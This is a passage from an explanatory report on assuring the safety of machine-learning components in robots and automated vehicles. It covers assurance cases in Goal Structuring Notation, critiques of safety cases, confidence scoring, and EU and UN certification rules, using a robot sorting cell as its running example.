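| Hazard analysis, measured light levels, number of reaches | Still valid if the cell and the task stay the same |
| Tests of the scanner, mat and brake | Still valid if the update doesn't affect their hardware, software or timing |
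| Test images | Reusable if the developers haven't trained on them |
| The network's miss rates and the closed-loop simulations | Gather again |
| The monitor's detection rate | Gather again, even if the monitor is unchanged |
| Indicator data | Keep as a record of the old version and start a new count |

Retraining a network changes its internal activity, so a monitor that uses that activity needs new training as well as new tests. UL 4600 requires companies to record which version of the system produced each set of indicator data. It also calls for them to consider, before an update, whether the indicators need to change.

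Stored operating data can speed up the new tests. If the company has kept the video of the last million reaches and the mat's record of when each one happened, it can run the new network on all of them before installing it. This would quickly reveal that the new version misses bare hands the old one detected. This test is still offline, so the closed-loop simulations have to follow.

An update can also invalidate evidence about parts that engineers didn't touch. If the new network takes a tenth of a second longer to process an image, the worker and the arm can come 0.26 metres closer before braking starts. The brake works as well as before, but a safety zone sized for the old reaction time is now too small. In a cell where the laser scanner performs the safety function, the same delay might slow the sorting, but the arm would stop for a person just as quickly.

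## How does an assurance case join evidence to hazards, and how far can it be trusted?

An assurance case contains test results, the conclusions people drew from them, and the reasoning that connects the two. When a retrained network takes longer to process an image, engineers can use the case to find which safety claims depended on the old timing. A folder of test reports wouldn't help much, because it contains only the results.

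*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of an assurance case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the camera misses at most one reach in 500,000". *Evidence*, such as a log of 1.5 million reaches without a miss, establishes a fact. The *argument* is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it consists of the rule of three and the reasons for expecting future reaches to resemble the recorded ones. If the log is accurate, most of the remaining doubt concerns those reasons.

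### Goal Structuring Notation

According to Sivakumar and colleagues, companies typically write assurance cases as free text, while researchers prefer diagrams. The most popular diagrams use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

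| Element | Shape | Example from the sorting cell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The risk of contact from insufficient distance is acceptably low |
| Strategy (how smaller claims support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Argue over each step from a hand entering the safety zone to the arm restarting |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Measured stopping times |
| Context (what the claim refers to) | Rounded box | "Acceptably low" means at most one failed stop in 250 million reaches, with the belt at 0.1 m/s or less and at least 100 lux of light |
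| Assumption (a statement deliberately left without support) | Oval marked A | Hands move at no more than 2 m/s |
| Justification (the reason for a choice) | Oval marked J | Performance level d is the default for a protective stop |

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), solid-headed arrows lead from each claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows can't form a loop, so a claim can't support itself. A hollow diamond marks a claim whose support hasn't been developed yet. According to the GSN standard, using GSN to document an argument "does not establish the truth of that argument". The notation only makes the argument easier to read and challenge.

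### The branch for "insufficient distance"

Suppose the sorting cell has both a camera and a pressure mat. The top claim allows one failed stop in 250 million reaches, the limit for level d. The engineers give half of this allowance to missed hands and half to failures of the controller and brake. The earlier limit of one camera miss in 250,000 reaches would use up the whole allowance, so they halve that limit to one in 500,000.

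The table shows the claims below the top claim, with invented evidence. It also gives each claim a *defeater*, which is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The camera misses at most 1 reach in 500,000 | 1.5 million reaches in working cells without a miss | Nobody in the trial wore dark sleeves at dusk |
| The mat misses at most 1 reach in 1,000 | 3,000 test reaches without a miss, by people of different weights | Some workers lean in from beside the mat |
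| The camera and the mat fail independently | Design analysis: one responds to light and the other to weight | Both signals pass through the same cable |
| The safety zone is wide enough | Measured stopping times and the ISO separation formula | The brake pads were new when engineers measured them |
| The controller and brake fail at most once in 500 million reaches | Manufacturers' failure records | The records come from machines that brake far less often |
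| The arm stays still until the zone is clear | Review of the restart rule, and closed-loop tests with hidden hands | The simulated worker never reached in from behind the arm |

GSN has an extension for such doubts, in which a dashed arrow connects a challenge to its target and a cross marks anything the challenge has defeated. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that people easily challenge sound evidence when they should challenge the conclusion drawn from it. For example, the camera log in the table may be accurate, so a reviewer should attach the challenge about dark sleeves to the arrow between the log and the claim. If the reviewer records it as a problem with the log, somebody may recheck the log, find no mistakes and dismiss the doubt.

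Even if all six claims are true, the top claim follows only if there is no other way for the arm to get too close to someone. The cleaner who reaches under the belt at night would invalidate this inference without affecting any row of the table. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, join the hazard analysis to the diagram. In the sorting cell, engineers could give each unsafe control action its own claim, making it easy to see if the argument had left one out.

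### What to re-examine after a change

When something changes, engineers can start from the affected element and follow the arrows back up to every claim that relies on it. How much they have to redo depends on the kind of change:

- *A new model.* The camera log describes the old network, so the claim about missed reaches loses its support.
- *A flaw in a dataset.* Suppose somebody discovers that 2,000 test images were also in the training set. The network behaves exactly as it did the day before, but the test results no longer support the claims that cite them. Engineers have to repeat the tests on new images, and may find that the network was good enough all along.
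- *A new hazard.* The existing evidence remains valid for the old hazards. The top claim has a gap until engineers have added a branch for the new one.

This works only if somebody has recorded the right connections. An engineer who never connected the network's processing time to the safety zone won't think to check the zone after retraining. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes the search for such connections as "detective work", because many existing cases leave their context and assumptions unstated. It proposes GSN as a remedy because GSN diagrams show individual elements and their dependencies. Updating the diagram by hand also takes time, which Sivakumar and colleagues consider a particular burden for teams that change their software often.

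Lee and colleagues also point out that when a system uses another company's AI model, the supplier may update the model without telling the system's owner, who then doesn't know there is anything to re-examine. A robot maker could require notice of updates in its contract, or run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

An assurance case can link hazards to evidence and still be wrong about the machine. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), severely criticised the aircraft's safety case.

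In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the Nimrod inquiry, which he led. The manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base, very few of whom knew it existed. They left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

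According to the Review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the safety case became paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

The Review also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. A worker in the sorting cell, for example, might know that the night shift props up the mat to clean under it, which a consultant who has never visited the cell would not know.

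His view that a better case would have saved the aircraft is plausible, because the danger was visible in the design. But a good hazard analysis without a formal argument might have saved it too. It is also unclear how well such recommendations work, since Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made similar criticisms years before the Nimrod fire. Witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote ineffective safety cases, and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice.

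### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to the approach itself. She set out her criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised it in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list post about a newspaper article on chemical accidents. Her main charge is confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and she expects reviewers to have the same bias. An engineer who trusts the hand detector may run the trial in summer without thinking about the light, and a reviewer impressed by 1.5 million reaches may not ask about it either.

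Leveson also doubts that regulators can judge every kind of argument a company submits. She describes a European regulator who accepted probability calculations because the systems were too complex for his staff to understand in detail. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. Staffing is another obstacle. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly trained people overseeing 105 offshore oil installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience, and notes that civil aviation has an excellent record without safety cases.

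Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write them only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends a common remedy, which is to make people look for reasons the system might be unsafe. For the arm, the company could ask a second team to spend a week looking for defeaters and judge that team by how many good ones it finds.

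Tracy White, who works with safety cases in a regulated industry, defended them on the same mailing list. White argued that prescriptive rules let a company say its product is safe because it did *x*, *y* and *z*, without explaining why those steps are enough for this particular product. The argument is strong for learned components, which are too new to have rules based on long experience.

Aviation's safety record isn't conclusive. Leveson herself calls it "dicey at best" to attribute differences in accident rates between countries to their regulation, and comparisons between industries have the same weakness. But her staffing argument is hard to rebut, because an assessor with two days to review a 200-page case can't examine every step in it.

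### Can a score measure confidence?

Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate a single number for how far to trust the top claim. An analyst rates their confidence in each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings up the diagram.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used a weighted average. Only two came with any empirical assessment, and most proposers just showed that their formula gave a plausible result on an example. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered the inputs to look for implausible results, which they found for nine of the twelve techniques.

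Suppose an analyst is 99% confident in five of the six claims in the table and has no confidence in the one about the arm's brake. The average is 82.5%, which looks high even though the arm may not stop. Multiplying the six numbers gives zero, which is more sensible, but multiplication also makes the machine look more dangerous when the analyst splits the argument into more claims. With 100 small claims and 99% confidence in each, the result is 37%.

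In a paper on assurance cases, the software company BlackBerry QNX accepts part of the criticism. Rough guesses such as "about 60%" can produce an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%, and this false precision can mislead. But the company points out that without numbers, engineers are less able to test how much each doubt affects the conclusion. Such testing is a reasonable use of the numbers. If the score barely changes when the analyst doubts the mat but falls sharply when they doubt independence, the team knows to collect more evidence of independence, even if the score itself means little.

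Graydon and Holloway call only for further validation before anyone uses these scores to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Their criticism applies to calculated confidence in an argument, so it doesn't affect a measured miss rate. But it is relevant to conservative Bayesian inference, because the 95% confidence that engineers start with is a judgement about an argument.

### SimLingo

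A 2026 safety case for SimLingo, an experimental driving system, shows that an argument can be clear even when the evidence for it falls far short. SimLingo is built on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into driving actions.

Yu and colleagues began with a hazard analysis. They listed five functions of the system and nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes and reversing. For each situation, they considered what a dangerous instruction could cause and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They added "safe events", the expected results of following a safe instruction, because an ordinary hazard analysis covers only what goes wrong.

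They then wrote two reusable GSN patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones, and filled them in for SimLingo. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The claim's context limits it to CARLA, a driving simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.

The case usefully separates two goals that can conflict, refusing dangerous instructions and carrying out safe ones. A car that refused every instruction would meet the first goal and fail the second. The case also makes clear that whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation.

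The support for the top claim is much weaker. Yu and colleagues describe no experiment of their own to measure how often SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions. For each of the lowest claims, they look for suitable evidence in the system's existing documents. Their procedure has no separate step for finding evidence against the claim, which makes the bias that Leveson describes more likely. One reason they give for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator, which is not a safety argument.

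Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, malicious instructions, and conflicts between the system's visual and text inputs to future work. Ambiguous instructions are hardly rare, since a passenger might say "go now" at a yellow light. The assurance case supports a claim about what must be shown before SimLingo can be considered safe, and Yu and colleagues present it partly as a way to find remaining safety gaps. Claiming that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use" would require test results, even for use in the simulator.

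Other papers have this problem too. Sivakumar and colleagues observe that researchers who propose methods for machine-learning safety cases often don't test whether a real network satisfies the claims, and seldom publish a complete case. SMIRK's developers are an exception, since they tested a real network against the claims and published the complete case.

### Assurance 2.0 and the doubts that remain

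Bloomfield and Rushby want a stricter kind of case, called Assurance 2.0. The argument should be *indefeasible*, meaning its authors and reviewers have searched for defeaters so thoroughly that they expect no credible new information to overturn the conclusion. It should also rest on established theories. For example, engineers understand friction and wear, so they can explain why brake tests at two temperatures also apply to the temperatures in between.

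This reflects a demand for near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking of a design into three tasks: showing that the specification captures the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. Extra content is common even in ordinary software. For example, a programmer who needs only the trigonometric functions may install a whole mathematics library.

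All three tasks are feasible for the arm's brake controller. For the hand detector, engineers can't check the weights against a written specification, or separate the weights that detect hands from those that respond to something irrelevant, such as the logo on the company's gloves. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider near-complete understanding of such components infeasible, so they prefer to rely on simpler guards.

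The standard is demanding, and nobody can prove that a case has met it, because reviewers may have missed a defeater. They must also judge which defeaters are credible. In June, for example, the people at the sorting cell might have dismissed dark sleeves at dusk as far-fetched.

When part of the claim depends on a camera, some doubt will remain. It helps to record where in the argument each doubt arises, because the remedies differ. If the stated context may omit a relevant condition (Burton and McDermid's "ontological uncertainty"), engineers have to observe real working shifts. Doubts about the evidence may call for an extra sensor, and doubts about inferring winter performance from summer results may call for a trial in dim light.

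The measured rates are still evidence in the case, but people have to argue in words that those rates apply to the cell being assessed. Operating data may later settle some of the doubts. For the doubts that remain, the case should at least name the person who accepted the risk and the indicator that would show they were wrong.

### Do assurance cases improve anyone's judgement?

There is little experimental evidence that reviewers make better decisions with an assurance case than without one. Leveson complained in 2014 that few objective studies had compared safety cases with other forms of regulation. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that little was known even about what safety experts thought of the benefits and difficulties of assurance cases. Habli and colleagues rightly point out that nobody has shown whether most other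 safety activities are effective either.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the structure of an argument. The experiment concerns the people who write safety cases, so it doesn't show whether having an argument helps assessors find more mistakes. A fairly simple test would be to plant ten flaws in the evidence for a sorting cell, such as a trial that omits dim light, and give that evidence to two groups of assessors. Only one group would also get a GSN argument, and researchers would count the flaws each group found. The argument might help assessors by showing where each result matters, or it might make them less suspicious.

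### Language models as authors and critics

Assurance cases take a lot of work to write and check, so researchers have tried using language models for both. Yu and colleagues cite work by Mithila Sivakumar on drafting safety cases with GPT-4 and by Kimya Khakzad Shahandashti on finding defeaters with GPT-4 Turbo. Both studies date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to how current models perform.

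Using a model to draft the argument is riskier than using it to suggest defeaters. A model can write a fluent argument for almost any claim, so a company could produce a Nimrod-style document in an afternoon, and the assessors would have even more to read. With defeaters, an engineer can check each suggestion and discard the bad ones. A question such as whether anybody tested dark sleeves at dusk is useful whether or not the model understands robots. But a long list of trivial doubts would waste time, and people given a short list might think they had considered everything. The planted-flaw experiment could test this use too, by adding a third group of assessors who get the model's list of defeaters.

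## What do regulators and certifiers accept as proof?

A manufacturer can write an excellent assurance case for the sorting cell and still have no right to sell the machine. The law determines who must check the case and what else they may ask for. Assessors work with three kinds of evidence:

- *Process evidence* concerns how a company works. An auditor might confirm that engineers review the training images and that somebody signs off each review.
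- *Product evidence* concerns one version of one machine, such as its measured stopping times or the number of hands its network missed in a trial.
- *Field evidence* comes from machines in use, such as a count of the reaches that a pressure mat registered and the camera missed.

Strong evidence of one kind doesn't make up for a gap in another. A careful company can still train a poor hand detector, and a detector that passed its tests can perform worse when the light changes.

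### Machinery in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Makers of most machines will continue to assess their own products. They compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which they need to sell the machine in the EU.

Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists the exceptions, where a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by an EU state) must take part. Two entries concern learned components. They cover safety components and built-in machine systems that perform a safety function and have "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

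Locherer and colleagues describe three routes through this assessment.

| Route | What the notified body examines | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination (Module B), then production control (Module C) | A specimen of the product and its documentation. The manufacturer then vouches for the rest of the production run | Product |
| Full quality assurance (Module H) | The manufacturer's quality management system | Process |
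| Unit verification (Module G) | The individual machine and its documentation | Product |

A firm that builds every sorting cell differently would probably choose unit verification, while a large manufacturer might prefer full quality assurance. The two firms could therefore bring the same hand detector to market with quite different evidence.

### Does a frozen network "evolve"?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and Locherer and colleagues note that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, doesn't either. Regulators and manufacturers could therefore disagree about whether the term covers networks like the hand detector, whose weights stay fixed after training.

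On a narrow reading, a network evolves only if it keeps learning in service. A frozen network's behaviour does not change, so its manufacturer could assess it without a notified body. The Regulation's safety requirements give this reading some support, because under them manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves after sale.

On a broad reading, a network evolves when it is trained, even if it doesn't learn in service. The reasons for wanting an outside assessor still apply after training stops, because nobody wrote a full specification of the network and nobody can check its weights by reading them. The narrow reading, which counts only learning in service, would also be easy to exploit. A manufacturer could retrain the network every month, install the new weights as an update and still maintain that the network never learns in service.

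The Bolzano arm's sorting component learns during the shift but has no safety function as long as the braking works. Its hand detector has a safety function but doesn't learn if it is frozen. Under the narrow reading, neither would then need a notified body under these two entries, even though a worker could lose a finger if the detector misses a hand.

People who have to apply the rule seem to favour the broad reading. Locherer and colleagues read the requirement as covering safety components that use machine learning. Paul Newman, chief executive of the British company Oxa, says that machinery relying on machine learning for safety functions "can no longer be self-declared" (Browning, 2026, *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*). Newman has an interest in that view, because his company already has a certificate and some of its competitors may not.

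The dispute matters less for a camera system that a company sells separately to detect people. Such devices are on a second list, in Part B of the annex. Their makers can avoid a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and the existing standards for such devices were not written with neural networks in mind. (A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of legal conformity once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.)

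### What the AI Act still requires of machines

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B, and the other requirements have to come through the product's own law. Under Section A, the Act's own requirements and checks would have applied on top of the Machinery Regulation. Locherer and colleagues describe that combined route, which is now out of date.

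The European Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, using delegated acts (detailed rules that it makes under powers from Parliament and the Council). They must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect these parts of the AI Act:

- the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness;
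- the duty to have a quality management system;
- the duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

These would cover process, product and field evidence, but they will apply only to AI that the Act classes as high-risk. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. So if a frozen hand detector doesn't count as self-evolving, and nothing else about the machine requires a notified body, the 2028 requirements won't apply to it either.

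The definition of a safety component has also changed. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. Lawmakers explain in the preamble that AI meant only for things like convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. The sorting component seems to fit that description, but if bad sorting could send the arm towards the worker, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the component is outside the definition.

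The Machinery Regulation starts to apply about 18 months before the deadline for the new AI requirements. During that time, a notified body can assess a learned safety function against the Regulation's general safety requirements. A manufacturer that follows harmonised standards cited under the AI Act, or common specifications the Commission has adopted under it, is presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI until that regulation has AI standards of its own. The presumption covers only what the standard or specification covers, and an authority can rebut it.

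The amending regulation may also make it easier to collect evidence before sale. It provides for tests of these AI systems under real conditions, if a member state chooses to allow them and sets up a framework. A manufacturer could then run the sorting cell in a customer's factory through the winter, which would address the doubt about results from a summer trial.

Much still depends on the assessors. Locherer and colleagues report a possible shortage of notified bodies for AI-based safety systems, and they find that these bodies have no agreed, systematic method for assessing such systems. The AI Act now has a list of codes for notified bodies to declare which kinds of AI they can assess, including systems that process images and video. The list has no product code for machinery, because machinery is no longer in Section A. A body that assesses the hand detector will get its authority from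 the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer would do well to ask how many neural networks the body's staff have examined.

### A certificate for good management

In October 2026, EN 18286 became the first standard for the AI Act to be cited in the Official Journal. It covers the quality management system that the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. Following the standard can support a presumption that a company meets the quality management requirements, but not that its AI, such as a hand detector, is accurate enough.

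Suppose the company's engineers forget dark sleeves when they list the clothing workers are likely to wear. They collect images of everything on the list, a second team checks that the images cover the whole list, and a manager signs the record. An auditor would find the procedure complete and signed, but the arm would still fail to stop for a dark sleeve at dusk. Good management makes it more likely that, after the first report of a missed hand, somebody will add dark sleeves to the list and the engineers will repeat the right tests.

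Some findings of conformity have stronger support than others. CEDAR-42001 (2026) concerns audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It reports that 89.9% of audit rows conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming rows, or about 31% of all rows, reached the baseline high-assurance category. A buyer who sees only the word "conforms" can't tell whether a finding reached that category. These percentages describe audit findings about management, so they can't be converted into a rate of missed hands or injuries.

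### Oxa's driverless tractor

In December 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified a driverless tractor from Oxa under the new Machinery Regulation, six weeks before the Regulation starts to apply. The tractor tows trailers around ports and logistics yards. Browning reports that the assessment covered the tractor's perception of its surroundings, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) describes an assessment of the tractor's safety architecture, including the use of AI in safety functions and protection against system corruption.

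It is the first machinery TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Browning attributes this statement to TÜV SÜD, and Business Quarter attributes it to Oxa. Newman goes further and calls the certificate "a world-first for Physical AI", meaning AI in machines that sense and act on their surroundings.

By July 2025, TÜV SÜD had already assessed the safety and cybersecurity concept of a driverless yard tractor from Fernride, a Munich company, under the old directive (TÜV SÜD, 2025). This was a step towards the CE mark. Embotech, another maker of driverless systems, later received a type-examination certificate that, according to EVMagz, covers functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity in gated industrial sites. Oxa's claim to be first therefore depends on the role of AI in the safety functions.

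The press coverage contains very little of the evidence. Neither report on Oxa gives a miss rate, the number of test hours, the tractor's speed, or the weather and light for which the certificate is valid. Nor does either report state whether a conventional sensor can stop the tractor when the network misses somebody. Without that detail the certificate is hard to interpret, because the network's miss rate matters far less if such a sensor can always stop the tractor in time. TÜV SÜD may have examined this thoroughly, and companies have commercial reasons to keep such files private. Outsiders can conclude that an experienced assessor was satisfied, but they can't check why, whereas SMIRK's requirements and test results are published for anyone to check.

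According to Business Quarter, the certificate applies only to a specified configuration of the vehicle, and each operator must still assess the risks at its own site. A yard where drivers walk between parked trailers in the dark has different risks from one that is fenced and lit. Oxa takes legal responsibility for the complete vehicle, so a customer can hold a manufacturer responsible without first working out whether the software or the brakes were at fault.

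Oxa evidently expects to change the software, because its product includes tools for checking new releases before deployment. If Oxa used the type-examination route, it would have to tell the notified body about any change that might affect conformity. Retraining a perception network is surely such a change, for the same reasons that it invalidates earlier miss rates.

The first certified tractors are on their way to Dubai, where a joint venture between Oxa and the Dubai Future Foundation will use them in working ports. The earliest field evidence will therefore come from outside the EU, and European market authorities will have no power to demand it.

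### Automated driving under UN rules

Road vehicle regulators have gone further in accepting an argument as proof. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies one as UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types under a 1958 agreement. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China, and each country has to put it into its own law.

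The June vote did not bring Regulation No. 185 into force. According to a United Nations treaty notification (2026), the Regulation would be adopted under the 1958 agreement and take effect the same day, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of being notified. Because the notification came after the vote, the Regulation can't take effect before 24 December 2026.

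Both texts apply to vehicles that drive themselves at least some of the time without the driver watching the road. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show their system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case. A co-chair of the drafting group, quoted in session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum.)

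The careful-driver benchmark is reasonable but hard to apply. In one of SMIRK's simulated collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at about 16 metres per second. A person who needs one second to react would cover 16 metres before braking and roughly another 18 while stopping, so a careful driver surprised by the pedestrian would have hit them too. But a careful driver who had noticed somebody at the roadside might already have slowed down. Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the automated car should have slowed down too.

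A fixed test would avoid such disagreements, but developers could train the network to pass it without making the car safer elsewhere. A safety case is harder to game this way, but it depends more on the reader's skill. In November 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles submitted guidance to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently (GRVA, 2026).

Process evidence comes from audits. Under the draft global regulation, the manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers a vehicle's development, production, deployment and later use, with regular independent audits, both internal and external. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this approach as an alternative to explicit performance figures. So a manufacturer still has to derive its own limit on missed pedestrians, as the sorting cell's designers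 did for missed hands.

According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), product evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. UN News (2026) adds that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. These criteria matter because a manufacturer could otherwise submit a million simulated kilometres that omit difficult cases, such as pedestrians in dark coats.

Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. In the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 proposal to explain one paragraph of the draft, the assessor may choose scenarios from the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case. Some of these tests can be virtual, within the capability of the simulation tools. Tests chosen this way are better for checking the manufacturer's claims than for finding hazards it overlooked, because a hazard missing from both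 the safety case and the simulator is unlikely to turn up in them. Adding a few scenarios from accident reports would make the assessor less dependent on the hazards the manufacturer thought of.

The new rules make field evidence a legal duty. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must inform authorities of critical and significant occurrences, and that vehicles must record safety-relevant data. The value of the reports will depend on what counts as critical, and draft UNECE guidance contains thresholds and reporting templates for this purpose. Misses that cause no collision can go unnoticed, so authorities will probably learn more about collisions and hard braking than about these misses.

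The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They include performance requirements and tests, but lawmakers considered these insufficient for such complex systems. Manufacturers must therefore also provide documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and have a safety management system. The advantage of this combination is that a car with a persuasive safety case must still pass track tests, such as braking for a dummy.

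### Aviation, the United States and China

Aviation has been in Section B of the AI Act's annex from the start, so AI requirements for aircraft also come through the sector's own law. In Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union extended the list of aviation rules for which the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account". This duty is weaker than the one for machinery, where the new rules must reflect the Act's requirements and ensure a consistent level of protection by a fixed date. The amendments set no such date for aviation.

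The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, has published guidance on machine learning. The 2024 edition calls for "learning assurance", in which an applicant documents and checks the data, the training and the resulting model, much as aviation engineers have long checked software development. This gives the agency evidence about both the development process and the finished product before an aircraft carries passengers.

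In the United States, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the design before sale. Much of the public evidence about driverless cars there consists of crash reports and mileage from the field. That may change, as the American representative at the UN talks announced that the government would publish the draft global regulation for public comment. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety agency, sent the UN group an outline whose potential chapters include safety cases, safety management and verification methods. The outline isn't binding, so American manufacturers can't yet treat it as a list of what the agency will accept.

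China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation is also based on the draft global text, but adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer selling the same car in Europe, America and China may be able to reuse most of its safety case, but it will need to show additional results in China and may face no comparable review in America.

### From a legal requirement back to the robot arm

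The wording of these laws is general and leaves out details such as a worker's dark sleeve, so somebody has to connect it to the hazards of a particular machine. For the sorting cell, the Machinery Regulation's requirement on moving parts is a suitable starting point. Manufacturers must design these parts to prevent contact that could cause accidents, or fit guards or protective devices where a risk remains. They must also adapt this protection to people who share a space with the machine.

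| Step | Sorting cell with a camera and a pressure mat |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Moving parts must not cause accidents through contact with people |
| Event in the risk model | Insufficient distance |
| Measurable condition | A person is inside the protective separation distance, and the arm is still moving after its permitted reaction and stopping time |
| System target | At most one failed stop in 250 million reaches |
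| Requirement on the network | At most one missed reach in 500,000 |

The law supplies only the first row of the table. The robot standards supply the distance formula and the default reliability level, and the engineers must justify the division between the camera, the mat and the brake. An assessor can also read the table upwards to check that the network's requirement traces back to an event that could hurt somebody. If it doesn't, the developers may have chosen the number because they knew they could reach it.

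The evidence for that last row could include all three kinds.

| Evidence | Kind | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management certificate | Process | Engineers have a procedure for checking images and repeating tests after retraining | Whether this network detects dark sleeves |
| 1.5 million recorded reaches without a miss | Product | This version met the limit in the conditions of the trial | Conditions that the trial left out, and later versions |
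| Reaches that the mat registered and the camera missed | Field | How the current version performs during real shifts | Reaches that both sensors missed |

Suppose the trial took place in summer and the company starts selling the cell in October. The quality certificate is valid, the trial log is accurate, and a notified body has approved the design. By December, the mat has registered 12 reaches that the camera missed out of a million, when the limit implies about two. Only the field record reveals the problem, but the company needs the trial log and the quality system to deal with it. Engineers can see from the trial log that hardly any recorded reaches took place in dim light. The quality system should ensure that somebody investigates the 12 images, tells the notified body if the design has to change, and repeats the tests with dark sleeves.

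Locherer and colleagues suggest five missed detections in a row as a similar warning sign for a person detector. In the sorting cell, such a run delays braking, so an assessor can use this indicator to check for insufficient distance, which the network's average accuracy alone does not show.

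## Where has the chain from hazard to evidence broken in practice?

Assessors judge most of the chain before a machine enters service, but some weaknesses appear only afterwards. Several failures of driverless cars in the United States are documented well enough for outsiders to see which link failed. The chain can break because nobody identified the hazard, engineers specified the wrong condition, the evidence came from unrepresentative conditions, a monitor was missing, or people ignored a warning.

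### Uber's test car in Tempe

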